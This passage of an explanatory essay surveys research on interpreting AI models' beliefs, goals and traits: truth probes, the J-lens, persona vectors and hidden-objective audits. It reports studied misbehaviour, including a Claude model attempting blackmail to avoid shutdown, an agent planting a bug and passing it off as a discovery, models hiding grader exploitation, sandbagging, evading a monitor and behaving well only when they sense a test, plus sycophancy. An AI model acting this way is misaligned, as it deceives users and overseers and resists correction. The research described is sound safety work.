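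This log has the desire and the belief that Davidson's kind of explanation needs, but a log could still leave out which attitudes led to the action. A log for Ben would contain both his wish to keep his promise and his wish to read your letters, and you still wouldn't know why he fed the cat. You could find out from the fuller log that Chalmers also describes, which links each attitude to the ones that helped to produce it.

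No log could record everything. Someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and the list of such beliefs is endless. She also still believes that Paris is in France when she is asleep. In a network, lasting beliefs like this would be in the weights and momentary judgements would be in the activations, so a log could be limited to the judgements. Even so, Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

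### Why a concept is not yet a thought

Researchers can already find concepts inside a network. In 2024 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for Rwanda, sadness and the Golden Gate Bridge. Only about 100 features are active on each token, so a program could easily list them.

But if the list for one token contains "kill" and "humans", the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers therefore need to identify whole propositions, and Chalmers argues that even those are not enough. A model that represents the proposition that a war has broken out may believe it, want it to be true, or be supposing it to work out what would follow. A safety team would react very differently to the belief than to the goal.

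There are also too many propositions for each to have its own feature. A thousand names and 200 countries make 200,000 propositions about who lives where. If a story puts Greg in Italy and Maria in Peru, the list of active concepts is the same as if they had swapped homes. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that uses one probe to find the names, another to find the countries, and a third to match names with countries. The third probe works because the activations for a matching pair share certain values. With all three, the researchers could read "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations. But they had to choose the kind of proposition in advance, and the method doesn't obviously extend to goals.

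Some features may not stand for anything the model is thinking about. Claude 3 Sonnet has a sycophancy feature, which is active when the model flatters people or agrees with them too readily. A person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so Chalmers suggests this feature may mark a trait rather than a concept.

### A probe for truth

Most attempts to find attitudes have looked for beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask whether a language model internally marks claims as true or false and uses those marks to help determine what it writes.

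A researcher can look for such a mark by training a truth probe. She collects sentences she knows to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". She runs the model on each sentence and saves one layer's activations at the last token. Then she fits a simple formula that separates the activations for true sentences from those for false ones.

Suppose there are only two activations, which average 3 and 1 for true sentences and 1 and 2 for false ones. Her formula could double the first number and subtract the second. The averages give 5 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, so she puts the dividing line at 2.5. A new sentence with activations of 2.5 and 1 scores 4 and counts as true, while one with 1.5 and 2 scores 1 and counts as false. She then tests the formula on sentences left out of training. The probe never receives the words of a sentence, so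 its score depends on what the model has computed about them.

Probes like this have done well on such tests, but that doesn't mean they detect beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that another team had trained on sentences without the word "not". When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, where guessing would give about 50. This happened even though some of the probes tested had been trained on other negated sentences. The original probes may have picked up how often "Paris" and "capital of France" occur together, which doesn't change when "not" is added.

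Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a state should meet, at least to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief.

*Accuracy.* The internal state should correctly mark claims as true or false where we would expect the model to know the answer. If the model's success doesn't depend on getting these right internally, there is little point in crediting it with beliefs. But researchers can only check accuracy on settled questions, where the true claims are also the ones that are easy to confirm online and accepted by most Westerners, so a probe could have found any of these three properties.

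A model's beliefs should be coherent. If it is confident that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should be equally confident that the dog is to the left of the cup, and should doubt that the cup is not to the right. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, coherence alone is not enough to identify beliefs, because what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories is also fairly coherent.

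*Uniformity* means that the same formula should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. If truth lies in one direction for geography and the opposite direction for arithmetic, the probe has not found a general mark of truth.

*Use.* The state should guide what the model does. Chalmers cites a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained to play the board game Othello. They used probes to read which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations for a black piece to those for a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

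### Words the model might say

Anthropic's researchers have since looked for a different kind of state, one that a model can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) began by asking, for each token in the vocabulary, which change to the activations in a given layer would make the model more likely to produce that token, either now or later in the text.

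In one text, raising an activation by 0.1 might raise the score of "spider" by 0.3. In another, it might raise the score by only 0.1. The rates are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. The researchers averaged such effects over a thousand texts, because they wanted a general readiness to say the word and not its role in one sentence. The result for each layer is a large table, *J*, which mathematicians would call an average Jacobian. To read a layer's activations *h*, they calculate

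scores = *W* norm(*Jh*)

Here "norm" is a rescaling that the model applies at the end of its calculation, and *W* is the model's table for turning its final activations into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that *h* inclines the model to say. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the J-lens.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" scored highly, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

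The model seems to have used the animal to work out the number, because swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. If the "ant" direction had simply contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment makes it harder to say what the model believes. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A dispositionalist would have to say that the altered model is disposed to answer questions as if the passage were French and to write as if it were Spanish. It has no clear belief either way, much like someone who insists that a shop has moved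 but walks to the old address.

The researchers compare these states to a global workspace. Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processes work separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can use. Every token in the vocabulary has a direction, but usually only about 25 directions are strongly active at once. Many later parts of the network respond to these directions. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each token across a wide band of layers, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on problems like the spider one fell almost to zero.

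This concerns access and not experience, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Removing the directions made the model describe its own "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language, but it had the same effect when the model described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model had been reporting feelings of its own.

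The J-lens also has the weakness that Chalmers found in lists of concepts. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how those concepts are related. The method can also miss ideas that take more than one token to name.

### Does Claude think this is a test?

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions are useful for judging a result that Gurnee and colleagues report. Sonnet 4.5, playing an email assistant at a company, read that an executive was having an affair, and then that he meant to shut the assistant down that day. As it read, high-scoring words included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

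The researchers removed the directions for nearly 30 words and word fragments of this last kind. Before the removal, the model wrote in 71 per cent of runs that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. Afterwards, it mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180. If the removal had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered runs would have been less than 1 in 8,000. A natural interpretation is that Claude had believed this was a test and had behaved well partly for that reason.

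The result is strongest as evidence that the model uses these directions, since removing them changed both what it wrote and what it did. The model also had other reasons to refuse, because it still did so in 93 per cent of the runs with the directions removed, often writing that blackmail is wrong.

"Fake" was accurate here, but it would also have been accurate if the model registered "fake" whenever it read about office affairs. To rule that out, researchers would need to check whether the model registers "fake" for genuine emails that are equally lurid.

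Coherence is harder to assess, because a single word can't be true or false. "Fake" might be part of "these emails are fake", "these emails are not fake" or "he sent his wife a fake invoice".

It is also doubtful that the word "fake" marks the same thing in every case. It scored highly when another Claude model read search results that someone had made up, which suggests a general marker for things that aren't real. But it also scored highly when a third model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. In that case, "fake" seems to have been about what the model itself was going to do.

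So there is good evidence that the model has a state related to fakery that affects its behaviour, but much less evidence that it believes this particular situation is a test.

### When the evidence fits several beliefs

Behaviour doesn't conclusively show what a model believes or wants either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody yet has the examples needed to check whether a lie detector for models works. Researchers need clear cases of honesty and strategic deception to train a detector, and they can't label those cases without already knowing what the model believes and wants.

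Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play. It may want its owner to have a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. A model that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained to summarise loan applications raises the same question. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about certain people. The DeepMind researchers think the habit is more likely, but they say somebody would have to investigate.

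Role-play adds another uncertainty. In one test of honesty, a model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers showed it prompts from this test and asked what job whoever wrote them probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

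A prompt may also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, so the researchers doubt it was just following instructions. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, it wasn't lying when it said so, even though it says something different in other conversations.

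With animals, we can usually guess the goal. If a hungry dog digs under a tree, it probably believes there is food there. With a language model, both the belief and the goal are uncertain, and different combinations of the two can explain the same action. In the blackmail experiment, removing "fake" may have led Claude to believe the shutdown was real, or to play a desperate assistant more wholeheartedly. The researchers suggest that models with tools may be easier to interpret, since their actions can contradict what they say.

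A belief, goal or trait may not correspond to any single state in the network, just as nothing in the chess program represented the idea of getting its queen out early. If a model's deceptions had no single state in common, Dennett could still call the model deceptive, but a probe trained on some of its lies might miss the rest.

### Bad code and bad character

Goals and beliefs explain particular actions. Researchers have also found states that seem to work more like character traits, some of them while studying a strange effect of training.

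In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. It gave answers like these about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

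They also trained a model on examples where the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That model didn't become broadly malicious, so insecure code alone doesn't seem to cause the effect. One explanation is that the earlier training made the model more like an assistant that would secretly harm its users, and such an assistant would give bad advice on other subjects too.

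Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this character inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's features before and after such training, and then steered the model with the features that had changed. The most influential was one they called the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made a well-behaved model misbehave, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour.

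Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A language model turned the description into pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and wrote questions to ask under each. The researchers then averaged the activations over replies that showed the trait and subtracted the average over replies that didn't. They called the resulting direction a persona vector.

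The researchers used these vectors to monitor models, to identify training examples likely to have bad effects, and to prevent those effects. They prevented the effects by pushing the model towards the bad trait during training. Suppose some examples would train a model to move 2 units in the direction of evil. If the researchers add those 2 units, training changes the weights less in that direction, so the model stays close to where it started when they stop pushing.

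### Is a persona a cause?

These directions affect behaviour, but that doesn't make "persona" a psychological explanation. Chen and colleagues could produce a vector for any trait someone can describe, and the vector's name comes from that description. A vector made from cheerful and gloomy replies would make a model sound cheerful, but that wouldn't mean the model was happy.

The security class example is a better argument for a psychological reading. The code was just as insecure, but it implied something different about the assistant who wrote it. Someone could have predicted that this would matter by thinking about the assistant's character, but probably not by thinking only about the code.

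The toxic persona feature is active even when a model is only reading a villain's words, so it can't just mean that the model is a villain. The feature seems to represent a type of character, which the retrained model then plays as the assistant. It explains the model's answers in the way that Lady Macbeth's ambition explains the lines of an actress playing her. To explain why the model gave a particular piece of bad advice, we would still need to know the model's goal, which the feature doesn't include.

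Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that the usual assistant is more than one role among many. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to reply as one of 40 other characters, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often scored highly. They didn't when it was about to reply as Claude, or in a version of the model not yet trained as an assistant. The trained model seems to register when it is playing someone else. That is less than a self, but the landlady and the railway engineer could share it.

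Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had then begun to misbehave more widely. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained this model first on documents about ways to cheat and then by rewarding it in coding exercises. When it was asked for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" scored highly at the start of its reply, but not in a comparison model. Gurnee and colleagues take these words as a sign of deceptive intent.

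The model may instead have just learned to associate code with cheating, as a fraud investigator might, because the documents it read were about cheating at code. The words were already there after it had read them, before it was rewarded for cheating. They also appeared only with coding prompts, which fits an association with code better than a generally bad character. If removing these directions made the model cheat less, that would support interpreting them as intent, because a mere association shouldn't affect what the model does.

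### Choosing the mental word

The main objection to all this research is that people who look for minds in networks will read mental terms into whatever they find. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out a sentence. The subject nearly always appeared in its activations anyway. The word "damn" also appeared, in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the version without assistant training. It never appeared when they told the models to think about the bridge.

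"Damn" may be a response to the instruction and have nothing to do with the failure, so it may not show that Claude is annoyed with itself. The researchers admit that they haven't ruled out this explanation. Doing so would be difficult with prompts that almost always lead to failure, because they would need enough successes to see whether "damn" goes away.

Controls can deal with part of the objection, for example by checking that the effect comes from the state given the mental name. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the puzzles with a hidden step. They found each intermediate idea without using the J-lens, then divided it into a part the J-lens could express in words and the rest. The part the J-lens could express made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent of trials,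 and in 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from affecting the part in words.

Another control is to try the method on a model with a known secret. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in the automatic graders used in training, and to hide this. At the start of this model's replies, the J-lens found "reward" and "bias" among the leading words, even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. It found neither word in a comparison model. This is reassuring, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that attempts to train a belief into a model sometimes fail, so researchers must also check that the training worked.

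Outsiders can also push for better tests. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their queries. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, so they were well placed to notice where a comparison with the brain was too loose.

The hardest test of a mental description is whether it predicts something new. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with the words it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it only on its answers.

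They then tested the trained model without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on a task in which an agent had planted a software bug and passed it off as a discovery. On a scale from 0 for a full confession to 1 for a lie, training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the original model. In a second test, on role-play with a hidden deceptive instruction, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it to 0.23. In this test, however, the removal also made the original model more deceptive, so the result is less clear.

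Someone who had merely attached mental words to directions would have had no reason to expect the improvement in honesty. But the improvement doesn't prove that Haiku values honesty. Chalmers would let researchers speak of goals in a looser sense that applies even to a thermostat. This sense doesn't require a mind, but researchers would still have to show that the model's goal is honesty and not, for example, sounding principled. A model with either goal might confess to the planted bug. The two goals would lead to different answers when the honest answer makes the model look bad and a principled-sounding evasion is available.

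## What each kind of explanation is good for

People with different questions about the same AI behavior may need different explanations. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users. It tells Maya that her poem is extraordinary, and it praises her friend's unworkable restaurant plan just as highly. An engineer at the company wants to stop the flattery, Maya wants to know whether her poem is any good, and a regulator wants to know whether the company is selling something harmful.

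### Predicting the next compliment

One psychological explanation is that the chatbot wants to please its users. Another is that it has poor taste and believes the poem is good. Maya can test these by starting a new conversation and saying the poem is by a rival she can't stand. A chatbot with poor taste should still praise it, while one that wants to please her should find fault with it.

If the chatbot does find fault with the rival's poem, the first explanation also predicts how it will behave in conversations unrelated to poems. It should agree with Maya when she gets a date wrong, and play down a bug in software she is proud of. But the chatbot may only have a habit of praising whatever a user calls her own. That habit would produce the same result with the rival's poem, without giving us any reason to expect the chatbot to agree with a wrong date.

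LIME, the method that showed that the wolf classifier relied on snow, makes narrower predictions, because it assumes only that a system behaves simply close to any one input. Suppose somebody scores the chatbot's praise from 0 to 10. Maya's message mentions "my poem" and the year she spent on it, and gets 9. If she writes "a poem" instead, the score is 5. If she leaves out the year, it is 8, and if she does both, it is 4. This formula fits all four scores:

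praise = 4 + 4 × (her own work) + 1 × (a year's effort)

Each bracket is 1 if the message mentions that fact and 0 if it doesn't. So ownership matters four times as much as effort, at least in messages very like this one. A related method, tree extraction, covers a wider range of inputs. It trains a decision tree, a kind of flow chart, on a system's behaviour so that the tree gives roughly the same outputs as the system.

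In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) call both methods "top-down" and compare them to psychology, because they start from behaviour and don't look inside the system. But neither method attributes beliefs or desires. The formula fits a chatbot that wants to please Maya just as well as it fits one with a habit, so a criticism of LIME isn't necessarily a criticism of explanations by beliefs and desires.

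*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether also being able to see inside a model helps to predict behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked for odd replies, mostly to real users' messages, and edited the messages to find the cause. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies when two of the names in it were "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

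The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs Opus could also use one of three tools that read activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two, which are newer, describe activations in English. None of them improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the message and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly described the connection as causal for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. With Maya's message, such a tool might output "her own poem" and "praise", and Opus would have to guess whether the first led to the second.

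The test didn't allow steering or activation patching, because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. It also covered only behaviour that a change of wording could explain, which anyone can check by changing the wording. Internal tools would be most useful where there is no such check, for instance in finding out whether a model behaved well because it took the situation for a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues think their result is a bad sign for those cases too, though it doesn't settle them.

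They also trained models to predict the effects of such edits on themselves, and the models got much better at it. But a second model trained on the same results predicted the effects on the first model just as well as the first model did. So even if the chatbot learned to predict its own flattery, that wouldn't show that it had special insight into itself.

### Repairing the fault

The engineer can learn from Maya's experiment what is wrong, but not which weights to change. Budding and Zednik criticize top-down methods for this. A flow chart could match everything the chatbot does and still have nothing in common with the calculation inside it, so the engineer has no reason to expect any part of the network to correspond to the chart's first box.

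They think "bottom-up" methods have the opposite weakness. Feature optimisation, which researchers used on the curve detectors, shows what a unit responds to. If the engineer finds a unit that responds to praise, she can turn it down. But she doesn't know how it works with the rest of the network, or even whether the chatbot uses it when it flatters people, so she can't predict how the chatbot will respond to the next user who shares a business plan.

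Budding and Zednik think that trust requires both prediction and control. For example, a carmaker should know when its software will fail to notice a cyclist and how to fix it. They recommend cognitive models, which describe the steps that lead to a behaviour. A good model has to reproduce the behaviour and match something in the brain or network.

They see promising examples in causal abstraction and in research on induction heads. These components look back through a text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to follow again. If a story has mentioned "Maya Okafor" and "Maya" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "Okafor". Researchers first found these components in a tiny network that could learn from examples in its prompt, then in a larger language model. Disabling them made the larger model much worse at learning from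 its prompt.

A cognitive model of flattery might have variables for the quality of the work, whose work it is and the amount of praise. If the engineer could find a state for each variable and show by swapping states that they affect one another as the model predicts, she would know both when to expect flattery and where to intervene. Budding and Zednik admit that this may not be possible for complex behaviour. The relevant states may be spread over so many layers that nobody can interpret them, and changing one may damage something else.

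The contrast between the two kinds of method is slightly oversimplified, because engineers can repair a model without directly editing its internals. Google DeepMind's researchers got Gemini to accept shutdowns just by rewriting its instructions. If the chatbot wants to please people, the engineer could tell it that honest criticism pleases users, or reward such criticism in training.

Internal repairs don't always need much explanation. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from this recognition and found that it then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They found the steering direction by comparing the model's activations on prompts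 about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user. They didn't know how the model recognised tests, but they hypothesised that it thought it was in one, and they used this psychological hypothesis to choose which prompts to compare.

What people can do with an explanation also depends on their access to the model.

| | If the chatbot wants to please people | If a certain direction in the network increases its praise |
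|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Reward honest criticism, and check advice about health and money as well as poems | Push against the direction, and check that the chatbot still praises good work |
| User | Hide whose work it is and which answer she hopes for | Very little, unless the company gives her a setting for it |
| Regulator | Require tests in which the honest answer is unwelcome | Require the company to monitor the direction, and have outsiders check that it still tracks flattery |

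### Circuits, directions or whatever works

An engineer who looks inside a model has to decide how much detail she wants. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that she shouldn't look for circuits. They compare a large model to the weather, a complex system that meteorologists study without following individual molecules. They also say that if a paragraph could capture what terabytes of weights do, we probably wouldn't have needed so many weights. Any explanation short enough to understand will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

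They also think the field has a poor record. In 2020 researchers set some of an image classifier's layers to random values and found that its saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the classifier, hardly changed. In 2023 Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that the model Chinchilla used for one task, but these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

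Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study representations, patterns of activity spread across many units. They think single components probably don't matter very much, because models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers. They think the engineer should find the pattern that goes with flattery and suppress it, without working out how the network produces it. The pattern is part of the mechanism, so this approach still explains the chatbot by its mechanism rather than by its beliefs and desires. They disagree with researchers such as Kästner and Crook about how finely to describe that mechanism.

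The argument from size is weaker than it looks, because the engineer needs a paragraph about flattery, not the whole model, and a few sentences were enough to describe the curve circuit. The worry about unusual cases is more serious, but it also applies to patterns. For example, a direction that accounts for praise of poems may have no effect when a user wants the chatbot to agree with him about vaccines.

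On interpretability's track record, Potts replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model, and that causal abstraction has improved steering. These are real benefits, but Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly ask what the research has done for safety.

Nanda and colleagues would decide by practical results. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for a while measured their progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but they didn't know how accurate was accurate enough. They learned more when they tried to use the features. For example, they had expected probes built from a few features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text, and this was mostly false.

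In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simple probes and steering work better. Since Maya's engineer already suspects flattery, she should start with prompts and a probe. A sparse autoencoder would make more sense if the chatbot were behaving strangely and she didn't know why.

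This approach depends on choosing a good test. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score well by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that plans its lies without writing them down. One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

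### Finding a goal that the model hides

Ordinary flattery is easy to notice, but it would be more worrying if the chatbot flattered only certain people and denied it. Researchers can test how well different methods detect such hidden behavior by planting it in a chatbot and asking someone else to look for it.

In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Marks and colleagues did this with their model that exploits automatic graders. Four teams with different access to the model searched for its goal without knowing what it was. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found it. People can therefore uncover a planted goal, but four teams are far too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck, and nobody can rerun the contest with people who already know the answer.

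Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start each investigation afresh. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not confess to it. The investigator could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

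With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58 per cent. A helper model wrote varied opening passages, and the model being investigated continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Two other tools that used a helper to write prompts reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. No tool that used the internals did as well, and steering the models towards honesty lowered the figure to 22.3 per cent, partly because it led to false admissions of faults.

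These averages combine very different results. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also used two methods to train them not to confess, one more effective than the other. For models that had learned from documents and had the less effective training against confessing, internal tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. With the more effective training, internal tools slightly lowered it, whichever way the models had learned their behaviour.

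Several of the 14 behaviours resemble the chatbot's. The investigator reliably found plain flattery just by chatting. It identified models that gave in to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64 attempts, but this rose to 41 when it had summaries of longer conversations that another program had held with these models.

Some models gave researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped to find this. But when another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated people from different companies. On the two models with the less effective training against confessing, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts and 14 of 16 attempts.

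Internal tools did sometimes provide a useful hint. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator succeeded in 8, because features related to regulation led it to ask about AI policy. This fits Nanda's view of what sparse autoencoders are good for, although two of the tools that only used prompts succeeded in 15.

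Good evidence didn't always lead to the right explanation. Another model became more and more peppy as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described this, but decided that the model was sycophantic and missed the actual behaviour. Someone already thinking of flattery could easily make the same mistake.

*Pando* (2026) tests how much internal methods add to what we can learn by prompting a model. It uses 720 models that follow a hidden rule for decisions such as when to buy a car. Some explain their decisions truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. When the explanations were true, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. But people mostly want internal methods for dishonest models, and *Pando* reports that most of these methods failed despite having access to the model's internals.

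However, some of this failure may come from how researchers trained the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of *Pando*'s models and found that training had made them worse at ordinary conversation. Retraining the models on the same rules by a different method largely repaired the damage. The logit lens, a simple tool that reads words directly from a middle layer's activations, improved most at revealing the rules in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but an internal tool that fails on a damaged model might still work on an undamaged one.

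Planted secrets can also be too easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a secret often shows up inside a model as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Flattery that arises naturally is usually triggered by something in the conversation, such as the words "my poem", so no unrelated concept stands out. A tool's success at finding planted goals is therefore weak evidence that it would find one that arose by accident.

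We can't rely on behaviour alone either. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another contest, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which talking to models wasn't enough to identify the ones deliberately doing badly in tests. A model can hide an ability simply by not using it, which makes this harder to observe than flattery, which has to appear in a chatbot's replies.

### A refused loan

A chatbot's flattery can harm people who never talk to it. Suppose Nadia applies for a business loan. The loan officer tells the chatbot that her business looks weak to him and asks for its opinion. The chatbot agrees, citing low profits, and he turns her down.

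Nadia wants to know whether the refusal was justified. "The chatbot wanted to please the officer" and "a direction for agreement was active" both explain the chatbot's advice, but neither justifies the refusal. Either explanation would still help her by showing that the chatbot's opinion added nothing to the officer's. A simple experiment could also show this. If the chatbot recommends the loan when the officer doesn't state his view, she has good grounds for an appeal.

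But her profits may really be too low, so the refusal could be right even though the advice was worthless. The bank therefore owes her reasons it is prepared to defend, such as the profit it requires for a loan of that size and evidence that it holds other applicants to the same standard. The officer can give those reasons without a mechanistic explanation of the chatbot or of himself, much as Zerilli's councillors can defend their ban on tall buildings.

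Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions that the law requires some assessments to be explainable. If a law required a bank to identify only which facts had influenced a decision, the bank might try to comply by using LIME. The result would depend on what the bank chose to vary. If it varied only the figures in Nadia's application, LIME might show that her profits mattered but miss the officer's remark.

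### Who should answer for it

We usually need psychological explanations of people to decide who is to blame. If the company's managers knew that the chatbot's training rewarded flattery, and released it because flattered users keep coming back, they are more to blame than if they had tested for flattery and missed it. A regulator will learn more about what the managers knew and intended from their emails and test reports than from the chatbot's activations.

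A mechanistic explanation can help show what the managers' decisions led to. Suppose the direction for agreement grew much stronger when the company trained the chatbot on users' ratings, and the chatbot judges Nadia's application on its merits when an engineer removes that direction. Then the training was probably a cause of the bad advice. Whether the managers should have foreseen this depends partly on how easily they could have checked. One of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost a dollar or two, so a large company could afford to look into a few odd replies.

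Even if the chatbot wanted to please the officer, that wouldn't excuse the company, which gave the chatbot that desire and sold the chatbot to the bank. The company might prefer to describe the chatbot as if it were a salesman who had ignored his instructions. But an employer who trained a salesman to flatter customers isn't excused by the salesman's own obligations, so the company wouldn't be excused even if Kelp and Simion are right that an AI system can have obligations.

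The loan officer isn't blameless either. He told the chatbot what he thought and then treated its agreement as a second opinion.
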